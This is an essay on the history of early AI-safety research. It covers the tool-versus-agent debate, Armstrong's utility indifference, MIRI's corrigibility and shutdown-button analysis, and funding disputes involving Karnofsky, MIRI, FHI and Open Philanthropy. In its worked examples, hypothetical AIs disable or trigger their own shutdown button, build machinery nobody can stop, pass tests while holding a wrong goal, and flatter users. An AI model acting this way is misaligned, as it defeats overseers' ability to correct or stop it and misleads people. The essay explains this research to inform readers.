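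Competition would give people a reason to let an AI planner act without human approval. Suppose the planner takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes a minute to approve it. A company that checks every trade makes about one a minute, while a rival that doesn't check makes 60. Karnofsky thought people would wait until they were confident it was safe. He pointed out that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car, and that connecting it to one was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Engineers have since built cars that plan a route and drive it.

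His own proposal also included a gradual move towards agents. Once people had seen that a tool's requests for data worked as intended, its developers could let it skip some of the human checks. One LessWrong reader asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time.

FHI's Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool's own advice could turn it into an agent. The AI is its user's most powerful resource, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could simply lead people to consult the AI constantly and do whatever it recommended. A reader objected that a tool with a limited task would finish and stop. Armstrong replied that the plan it suggested before stopping might still turn it into an agent.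 Another reader complained that nobody had defined when a tool becomes an agent, and that it was too early to speculate about how such systems might fail.

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would also be more intelligent, because systems that act and learn from the results will outperform those that only calculate. In his view, people will therefore be under pressure to build agents for their ability as well as their convenience.

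### Compensating an AI for shutdown

If people build agents, they will want to be able to stop them. The paperclip maximiser had a reason to disable its off switch even though its goal had nothing to do with survival. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to remove that reason without understanding the AI's other goals. He imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, taking control of either would only complicate its plans.

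Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to an AI and shutting down is worth 2. Its operators have a 50% chance of pressing a shutdown button. The AI can disable the button or press it itself, and either action reduces its payoff by 1. The table shows the expected value of each choice when the designers add different amounts of compensation to the value of shutdown.

| Compensation | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
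|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 13 |

Without compensation, the AI disables the shutdown button. If the compensation for being shut down is 12, the AI presses the button itself to collect it. If the compensation is 8, shutting down and continuing are both worth 10, so the AI has no motive to interfere.

A fixed amount would not work for long. If the AI won a lottery and continuing became worth 50, it would need a compensation of 48. The rule therefore has to recalculate the amount as circumstances change:

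compensation = E(normal utility | nobody presses the button) − E(shutdown utility | someone presses it),

where E means the expected value. In the example this is 10 − 2 = 8. Armstrong recommended linking the shutdown to a truly random event, such as a quantum measurement, because the calculation could involve dividing by zero if the AI worked out in advance what would happen. He also warned that an AI that improved itself might change its goals in ways that defeated the purpose.

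### The shutdown problem

In October 2014 MIRI released a paper that its researchers Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had written with Armstrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it does at least these things:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
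- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

They thought that a project should be abandoned if its agent could not be made corrigible. Making the agent uncertain about its goals would not be enough. A sandwich drone that is uncertain about its goal may ask its owner for instructions, but it treats them only as evidence about a goal it already has. Designers might tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI might learn which drugs satisfy people most, and then resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

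Penalties for deception had a similar weakness, because the AI would still look for ways to influence people that the definition of deception did not cover. Soares and colleagues compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the toaster.

To make the subject manageable, they studied a single button. They wanted a utility function that would make an agent

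1. shut down when someone presses the button.
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. not try to cause anyone to press it.
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey the button.
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Utility indifference achieves the first of these aims. It also keeps the agent from giving up any of its normal utility just to change the chance of a shutdown. But the agent then chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two failures.

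One failure concerns the agents the AI builds. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would take a little extra work, which would lower the value of the outcome by 0.1. If the machinery does not respond to the button, a shutdown would be disastrous, with a value of −1,000.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
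|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Value of shutdown before compensation | 2 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 7.9 | 1,010 |
| Value of shutdown after compensation | 9.9 | 10 |

The rule compensates the AI for the disaster, so the AI saves the 0.1 and builds machinery that nobody can stop. A worse disaster only increases the compensation. Armstrong's 2015 version of indifference avoids this failure, but an agent using it still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

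In the other failure, the AI arranges to be shut down if it has bad luck. Suppose a coin is about to land, and the AI's normal goal gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, its expected value is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given that the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensation makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm.

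The arm has no effect on the coin, and Soares and colleagues compared this to the complaint that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news" instead of changing the facts. An AI that could not reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that its operators would shut it down. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, but that the problem about building other agents would be harder to fix.

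Soares and colleagues also could not say how much an agent should sacrifice to keep itself and its machinery easy to shut down. An agent that put this above everything else might use all its resources repeatedly checking the shutdown button. Even "shut down" was hard to define. An AI that is halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling the machinery, but taking the building down safely might require part of the AI to keep running for days. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine, but used it as a small test case, which none of their proposals passed.

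*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposed almost the opposite, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. The obvious objection is that the AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, as in the table's third row, where the compensation was 12. Goldstein argued that designers could overcome this.

### Language models as tools and agents

By 2016 Karnofsky had lost confidence in his tool argument. He had once thought it might explain why so few AI experts worried about the Singularity Institute's concerns. But in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had come to know AI researchers better and had found no body of experts with strong reasons for being unconcerned. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he added that he hadn't seen AI researchers use his distinction between tools and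 agents when they responded to *Superintelligence*. He also wrote that reinforcement learning seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools, and that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still thought tools had some potential.

Eric Drexler later defended a similar idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains that he imagined a large collection of superhuman services, such as a translator that surpasses any human but has no goal except translating. These services could arrive before any superintelligent agent.

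Language models at first seemed to support Karnofsky and Drexler, because early chatbots only gave answers, which people could use or ignore. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2023, credits Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this. The person who started the discussion still thought Gwern's prediction was winning, because developers were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could. By 2025 and 2026, leading companies were selling agents that write and run code, use websites and work for long periods with little supervision.

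Tallinn's forecast was the most accurate. The basic software for such an agent prompts a model for the next action, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to make models better at this work. Karnofsky correctly expected general AI to be useful as a tool first, but he overestimated how long people would want to approve each step. He also expected users to get a clear view of the system's reasoning, which a language model's billions of numbers do not provide.

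Yudkowsky was right that much of the demand would be for software that acts. But his warning about turning English into mathematics does not describe how people instruct these agents. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter considered a story MIRI had used, in which a magic broom floods a workshop because it was told only to fill a cauldron. A robot controlled by a language model would probably fill the cauldron and stop, because it would understand what the person meant. The difficulty has partly moved to training, where developers still have to choose what to reward.

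Armstrong's method does not apply directly to the agents that companies now sell, because they have no written utility function to which a programmer could add a value for shutdown. Developers face a related problem if they reward an agent only for finishing its tasks, since an agent switched off halfway through gets no reward.

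## The dispute over whether this research deserved funding

GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator, had mainly assessed charities in fields such as international aid. By 2010 some of its followers wanted to know whether to give to the Singularity Institute. In *Singularity Summit*, a short post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky (2010) replied that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

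In the comments, Karnofsky compared giving to such charities to Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Beckstead answered that low probabilities alone do not make something a mugging. He gave the example of a voter in an American swing state, who may have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election but can still reasonably vote. He argued that it could likewise be reasonable to pay for a one-in-10-million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would save seven lives in expectation (10⁻⁷ × 0.01 × 7 billion). Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he objected to investing when he had no idea of the probability except that it seemed very low.

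In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. They spent about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for using more, though they said a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky agreed with them that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He doubted that they were the right team, because they had few achievements that would impress outsiders, and he suggested that people with unique insight into AGI should be able to produce better speech recognition or translation software. The staff worried that publishing such work could help someone else build a dangerous AI. Their worry had some basis, since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation in 2017.

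Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. In the exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn argued that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so the burden was on anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful. But a donor has to choose between many possible uses of money, most of which could be useful.

### Two objections to the plan

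Karnofsky posted his full assessment on LessWrong in May 2012. Two of his three main objections were that the institute had neglected tool AI and that even a supposedly Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous.

Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed a superintelligence with a Friendly utility function and written a formal argument for its safety, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. The argument might define safety wrongly, or the programmers' values might have terrible unforeseen consequences. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had made large changes. Complicated plans usually fail unless people can try them out and correct their mistakes, and this plan allowed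 only one attempt.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but a careful team could face such odds. If a design depends on 45 independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%.

Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky point by point that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added more reasons to worry. For example, the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but nothing proves that an agent can stably pursue a fixed set of preferences. He still thought people should try, because otherwise an unfriendly AI was almost certain.

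That reply works if somebody is going to build a superintelligent agent anyway. Karnofsky thought that building tools would be safer, and that the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents. Muehlhauser was therefore right that this objection depended on Karnofsky's objection about tools.

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's work would matter only in a very specific future, because it seemed to assume a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, he thought they might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that some of the work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

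Friendliness might also come with intelligence. Programmers judged IBM's quiz-playing program Watson by whether it answered as a well-informed person would, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped people, so in practice a program that did not do what people wanted counted as unintelligent. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

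Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute did not require a sudden jump, though he accepted that its name and Yudkowsky's arguments had given people that impression. It required only four claims:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks.
2. They will not necessarily do what people want.
3. People can do things to make a good result more likely.
4. They should start now, because the work may take a long time and there may be little warning.

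He gave one reason for the lack of warning that did not involve self-improvement. If computers become powerful and cheap long before anyone writes the software for AGI, people could go from one AI to ten billion as fast as they could copy the program. He called this a computing overhang.

These claims are a good reason for somebody to study the risk, but a much weaker reason to fund the institute's own theories, which could still become obsolete. Muehlhauser said the institute wanted to train experts who could judge which research would stay relevant. Donors would therefore be paying for its staff's judgement, which Karnofsky also doubted.

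Karnofsky was right that specialised and general AI would not be sharply separate, and that developers would often improve a system's helpfulness and its intelligence together. His 90% forecast has done badly. AI companies now employ teams to check whether their models are pursuing the intended goals, and these teams sometimes find that a very capable model is not.

### The institute as an organisation

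The rest of Karnofsky's post was about the institute's competence. The LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* reprints this part, and Muehlhauser answered it in the same reply.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| The institute had written a great deal but had not clearly answered the main objections | Partly true. Clear writing took money and people, and he had been producing introductions to the subject |
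| It lacked impressive endorsements, and well-known supporters such as the investor Peter Thiel did not seem to share its views | Generally true. It had not tried very hard to get any, though the leading AI textbook discussed its ideas |
| It avoided tests of its ability, such as making a commercial product | Products would distract from the mission, but it should test itself where it could |
| Its staff thought they were unusually rational, without good evidence | They were more rational than most people but had often overestimated how much |
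| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory | It first had to attract enough money and talented people |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080 | Two former employees took the money. The institute had won judgments against both, recovered several thousand dollars and tightened its controls |

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future grants. He thought this would help the institute's mission more than a donation would, because it would give the institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, supporters and experience. They also used different standards. Karnofsky compared the institute with every organisation that asks for donations, few of which worked on AI risk.

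The institute had already begun to change. Soon after the post appeared, Muehlhauser (2012) listed improvements since September 2011, when he and a new director of development, Louie Helm, joined. The institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports, records of what its major projects cost and a list of open research problems. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and it had hired an academic philosopher to explain timeless decision theory to other philosophers. He thought the list showed that the institute was reaching a basic level of competence, not that it was "looking really great".

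In the discussion that followed, Muehlhauser recalled that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience and solved most problems by reading what experts recommended and doing it. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He argued that the institute had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept supporting it, and that this was a reason not to follow Karnofsky's advice. Muehlhauser was less sure that the improvements had needed more money, since many of them cost very little.

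One reader worried that if the institute had overlooked basic advice about running a charity, it might also have overlooked basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another, who had seen several small charities make the same mistakes, thought the institute was quite normal. Poor bookkeeping is weak evidence about someone's mathematics, but better evidence about whether they look for outside criticism, which was Karnofsky's main concern.

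### Must safety come first?

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss the strategy of MIRI, as their organisation was now called. He brought two people who shared his doubts: Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. All five approved a summary of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published with an edited transcript.

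Yudkowsky thought a team would have to design an AI for safety from the beginning, because he knew of no method for turning an arbitrary powerful AI into a Friendly one. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning" and specialised algorithms, and he did not think a team concerned about safety would take that route.

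Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical research and persuasion. Building safety in from the start would require less research than adding it later, but somebody would have to persuade developers to do it.

Amodei tested MIRI's view by imagining that, within 10 or 20 years, Google builds a program that sees about as well as a person. The program has learned to do this statistically, somewhat as a neural network does, and nobody fully understands how it classifies what it sees. Customers use it to fly planes and guide robots. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put this vision module into a Friendly AI.

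In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to use the module if people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs about the world. A learned system that chose actions would make him more nervous, especially if it decided how the AI should rewrite itself, because one error could permanently change the AI's purpose. He would also worry about running existing algorithms on a computer the size of the moon. He thought a careful team could reuse parts of someone else's AI, but probably could not make the whole system Friendly afterwards.

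The two sides were therefore closer on machine vision than they first seemed. They disagreed about how much of an AI could safely be learned rather than designed, and developers have since left almost all of it to learning. A language model's knowledge of the world and its tendencies to act are stored in the same learned numbers, so it has no separate, carefully designed part for making decisions. Developers do much of their safety work after the first and largest stage of training, when the system already has most of its abilities.

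Steinhardt had predicted that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and he was right about the direction of the field. When neural networks came up, Yudkowsky said, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Muehlhauser's forecast of a "kluge" was also fairly good, but MIRI had chosen to prepare for a different kind of AI.

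Yudkowsky predicted more accurately whether people would understand these systems. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that answered questions. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find methods that worked, use them, and only later understand part of what was happening inside. This describes large neural networks well, since their developers still can't explain in detail most of what the networks do. Amodei had called transparency the "linchpin" of the argument, and Yudkowsky had conceded that Friendly AI would be much easier than he expected if transparency turned out to be easy.

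### Proof, testing and changed conditions

Steinhardt wanted to rely more on statistical evidence about how a system behaves. Yudkowsky accepted such evidence when the conditions stayed the same. For example, if you draw a thousand good balls at random from a barrel, you can trust that the next one has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad (1 in 1,002 if every proportion of bad balls was equally likely beforehand). But a superintelligence would have options that no weaker version had during testing, so the tests would not be random draws from the situations it would face.

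His example, as in his reply to Hibbard, was a machine that wants smiles and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. While it still needs people to get smiles, it makes them happy and passes 10,000 tests, so its programmers wrongly conclude that it values happiness. More tests of the same kind would not help, because an AI that values happiness and one that values smiles would both pass them. If the programmers considered the two equally likely at the start, they should still do so after 10,000 passes.

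Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. To make people smile in the first place, it would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy, and they doubted that an AI with that understanding would have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that because the world changes all the time, an AI that relied on surface patterns would break down long before it became a superintelligence, and its developers would have to build a more robust one.

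Yudkowsky answered that this was true of beliefs but not of values. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will soon make a bad prediction and can correct itself, but an AI that wants smiles will get smiles, and nothing will show it that it should have wanted something else. He said that with beliefs, "reality bites back". This was his strongest argument in the conversation because it explains why a system could become more capable while keeping a bad goal, though it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a goal.

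He wanted something close to proof because an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself could damage its goals at any step. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. He hoped to prove that the AI's way of reasoning would stay reliable through each rewrite, much as engineers prove that a chip design is correct without predicting what people will use the chip for. He did not expect to prove theorems about the outside world, which he thought logic described badly. Muehlhauser said that a safe AI would need testing and backup systems as well as proofs.

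Developers now rely almost entirely on testing, because nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a large language model. These models often cope well with situations unlike their training examples, as Steinhardt would have hoped. They also sometimes score highly on a task without doing what the developers wanted, which is a milder version of the smiles problem. For the reason Yudkowsky gave, good results so far do not show what would happen with a system that people could no longer control.

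Steinhardt agreed that giving an AI a good method for learning people's values was a real problem, but thought developers would have reasons to solve it even before AI surpassed people. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt could not name anyone. He mentioned programs that inferred from a person's driving how much the driver cared about things like smooth roads. Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would be working on the general problem in 30 years either.

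Less than four years later, Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, and companies later used it to train chatbots. Yudkowsky had badly underestimated other researchers' interest. But he had also warned that an AI's idea of what people approve of would include every way of fooling them into approving, and chatbots trained on approval do tend to flatter their users.

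### Who should do the work, and for whom?

MIRI was recruiting mainly mathematicians, but Karnofsky thought it should spend more time with people who worked on AI, such as Steinhardt's colleagues. He thought most academics lacked only "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it is important rather than familiar. He expected them to do good work on Friendly AI if someone could interest them in it for any other reason.

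Yudkowsky thought something else was missing, because people kept inventing theories of Friendly AI without asking, as a computer security expert would, how those theories could fail. Karnofsky replied that people say foolish things about any subject they have not taken seriously, and improve once it becomes a proper field. Amodei complained that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all his evidence that others lacked this skill came from Friendly AI, a field that hardly existed. He asked for an example from another field. Yudkowsky did not give one, and said he was reporting what he saw and had no firm theory to explain it.

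Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to present problems to academics. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into precise problems. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to make a problem "crisp" first, which could be half the work or more. This was why MIRI had spent so much time on the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky did not think the obstacle was especially important and allowed that it might never arise in a real AI, but it gave mathematicians a definite place to start. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but still assumed that MIRI considered it a real, if minor, obstacle.

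An exchange about off switches supports both of them. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that would have no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt thought known techniques might already solve this and suggested a program that always stops when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky objected that an intelligent agent could put its hand in front of the button so that the signal never came. After several more attempts, Steinhardt accepted that the full problem was hard but thought researchers should solve some simpler problems first. He did not see the difficulty at once from a description in English, but he understood it by the end of the conversation.

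Steinhardt later told Muehlhauser that differences in culture and communication might be a bigger obstacle than the length of MIRI's arguments (summarised in MIRI 2014). He said he would begin with the harm that badly engineered software can do and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. In 2016 he, Amodei, Christiano and three others took a similar approach in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described problems such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't mention the vase. The field has since grown mostly through machine learning, as the sceptics recommended.

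The last major dispute was over whether MIRI should build an AI or publish results for others. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing results to a reckless AI project at the last moment. He wanted to gather people who could do the research themselves, and thought the eventual project would have to be unusually careful, though it did not have to be in "MIRI's basement". He estimated that specifying how the AI should learn its values was only 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI to a high enough standard. Publishing that 90% could help anyone build an AGI.

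Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for any team Yudkowsky could train, and that it needed better AI tools and a large and varied academic field, like string theory. He expected governments and scientists to cooperate once they recognised a technology as dangerous. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a non-profit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one first. He also thought governments could not understand AI.

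Karnofsky was right that MIRI would not build the first powerful AI. Researchers now study real models in the kind of laboratory he wanted, with help from AI tools. Yudkowsky had warned that there might be too little time left to use such tools once they existed, and companies are also using them to develop AI faster. MIRI later became more hopeful about governments, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) describes its turn to policy and its efforts to promote cooperation to halt AI progress.

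### Open Philanthropy's verdict

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had changed his mind about more than tool AI. He now considered advanced AI one of the most important risks for donors to work on. He had also become more positive about people and ideas connected with effective altruism, and he put less weight on metrics and feedback loops, which he had criticised the institute for lacking. By then he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell.

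He was still not convinced by MIRI's research. That year Open Philanthropy reviewed five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best recent work, although it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging six years earlier, led the investigation. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano. Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

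Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that proves facts about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the use of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years.

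MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work in depth. If so, their verdict is weak evidence against MIRI, but it also left donors with little to go on except MIRI's own opinion. Two of the advisers had criticised MIRI in 2013. A third, Christiano, had worked with MIRI, had thought about the subject for longest and was the most optimistic about the research. The advisers' doubt about deep learning is more damaging, since deep learning has produced all of today's most capable systems.

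Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 for one year. It accepted that its assessment could be wrong and wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field. It credited MIRI with explaining in depth, as early as 2001, why it would be hard to give an AI the right values, but thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date.

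The reviewers had seen logical induction only as an unpublished result, and no outside academic had assessed it. After the paper came out, a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. This review was one reason for a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). In February 2019, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) recorded a further $2,652,500 over two years.

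## Shared people and money, and the entry into mainstream AI research

Several of the people who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016 had worked at FHI or with MIRI. Few people had studied the subject for long without working for or alongside one of the early groups.

### People who worked with several groups

| Person | Connections |
|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Worked at MIRI, became an FHI research associate, and wrote with Bostrom on AI races and on selecting embryos for intelligence |
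| Daniel Dewey | Was a Singularity Institute research associate, joined FHI in 2012, helped to write FLI's research priorities, then moved to Open Philanthropy |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Was FHI's administrator and became CSER's founding executive director |
| Stuart Armstrong | Worked at FHI and wrote "Corrigibility" with three MIRI researchers |
| Jaan Tallinn | Helped to found CSER and FLI, and gave money to MIRI |

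For a time Ó hÉigeartaigh divided his week between the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. According to Sandberg, he was able to work on the bus between them.

The groups also met at conferences in Oxford. At the first, in January 2011, participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. At the second, in December 2012, staff from FHI and the Singularity Institute discussed future plans. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. A year later Russell was in Berlin with Bostrom, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh after a workshop on biological risks at the German Foreign Ministry. Russell was therefore a prominent ally of the early groups in mainstream AI research before 2015.

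They also shared donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported the Singularity Institute and helped pay for its first Singularity Summit. The founders of DeepMind met him through the 2010 summit, and he and Tallinn became early investors in their company. Thiel and Tallinn were thus funding both research on the dangers of AGI and an attempt to build it.

These connections let ideas spread quickly. Bostrom could take up an argument from a LessWrong thread, and MIRI could use a method that Armstrong had worked out at FHI. But they also make agreement between the groups weaker evidence than it might appear. If FHI and MIRI both endorsed a claim about superintelligence, they may not have reached it independently.

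### Budgets and their effect on research

FHI was a small institute for its first decade. Based on Sandberg's figures, its income to 2016 was roughly £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. About 60% came from the Oxford school that James Martin had funded, which gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave about 20% (£900,000), and private donors gave the rest.

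Each funder had expectations. The Martin School wanted its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and supported their efforts to reach policymakers. Amlin wanted help with a problem in the insurance industry. Insurers estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes using the same few complex models, so one error could hit many companies at once. FHI and Amlin spent several years studying this and produced a scoring system for the risk in 2015. Sandberg thought the project was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed the research to another Oxford institute.

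FHI also had to satisfy the university. Appointment panels included members of other faculties, who had to understand what a candidate did, and hiring a senior researcher from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. On LessWrong, an FHI researcher defended the institute's scattered output by saying that "we have to chase academic funding pots". The researcher worried that the less relevant papers would put off private donors and leave FHI even more dependent on academic grants. One supporter guessed that FHI had to hire two or three people to get one whose work was as relevant to existential risk as Sandberg's or Toby Ord's.

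MIRI did not have these constraints because it relied on private donors, many of whom knew it through LessWrong. It could spend years on the Löbian obstacle without having to persuade a university faculty that the problem belonged to any discipline. But its donors mostly shared its assumptions and could not easily judge its mathematics, so they put little pressure on it to explain itself to people who did not already agree.

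*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates what organisations spent on reducing existential risk from superintelligence.

| Year | Estimated spending | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost entirely FHI and MIRI, in roughly equal parts |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Mainly the same two, with MIRI growing and companies starting to take part |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | More than 50 organisations |
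| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres as well |

By the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent in 2014. MIRI was still the largest technical group. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI had about one.

Estimated spending grew more than the research itself. The estimates put the cost of a company researcher at $300,000 a year, so a poorly paid researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI could add almost ten times as much to the total as before, even though the field had gained no one. Several important researchers made such moves in 2016. The estimates also leave out computer scientists who worked on reliable software for other reasons.

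After 2016 Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, granting it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It also made large grants to MIRI. The money came with fewer restrictions than academic grants, but both institutes, which had once answered to different people, now depended heavily on one foundation's judgement.

### From *Superintelligence* to Puerto Rico

In May 2014, the month of FLI's launch event, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in *The Independent* that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake. Newspapers were already interested in AI because Google had bought DeepMind in January and neural networks had improved rapidly at recognising images and speech.

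*Superintelligence* appeared that summer. Bostrom had developed it with a study group at FHI, and it brought together much of what the early groups had worked on, including orthogonality, convergent subgoals, oracles, value learning and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

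Many AI researchers were less impressed. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others doubted that AI safety involved any real science. According to Sandberg, this was one reason FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences. The book's sales still made the subject harder for researchers to avoid.

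In early January 2015, less than two weeks after MIRI announced its technical agenda, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people from the early groups. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) calls it a landmark event in the promotion of safe and beneficial AI. The conference led to an open letter, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed, and to a document on research priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The document covered four technical problems as well as the effects of AI on jobs and the law.

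| Problem | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a self-driving car's software always brakes for a detected obstacle |
| Validity | Is the specification what people want? | A robot vacuum rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects could empty its bag and collect the same dirt again |
| Security | Can an attacker manipulate the system? | Stickers that make a car misread a stop sign |
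| Control | Can people correct the system once it is running? | An agent that has no reason to disable its off switch |

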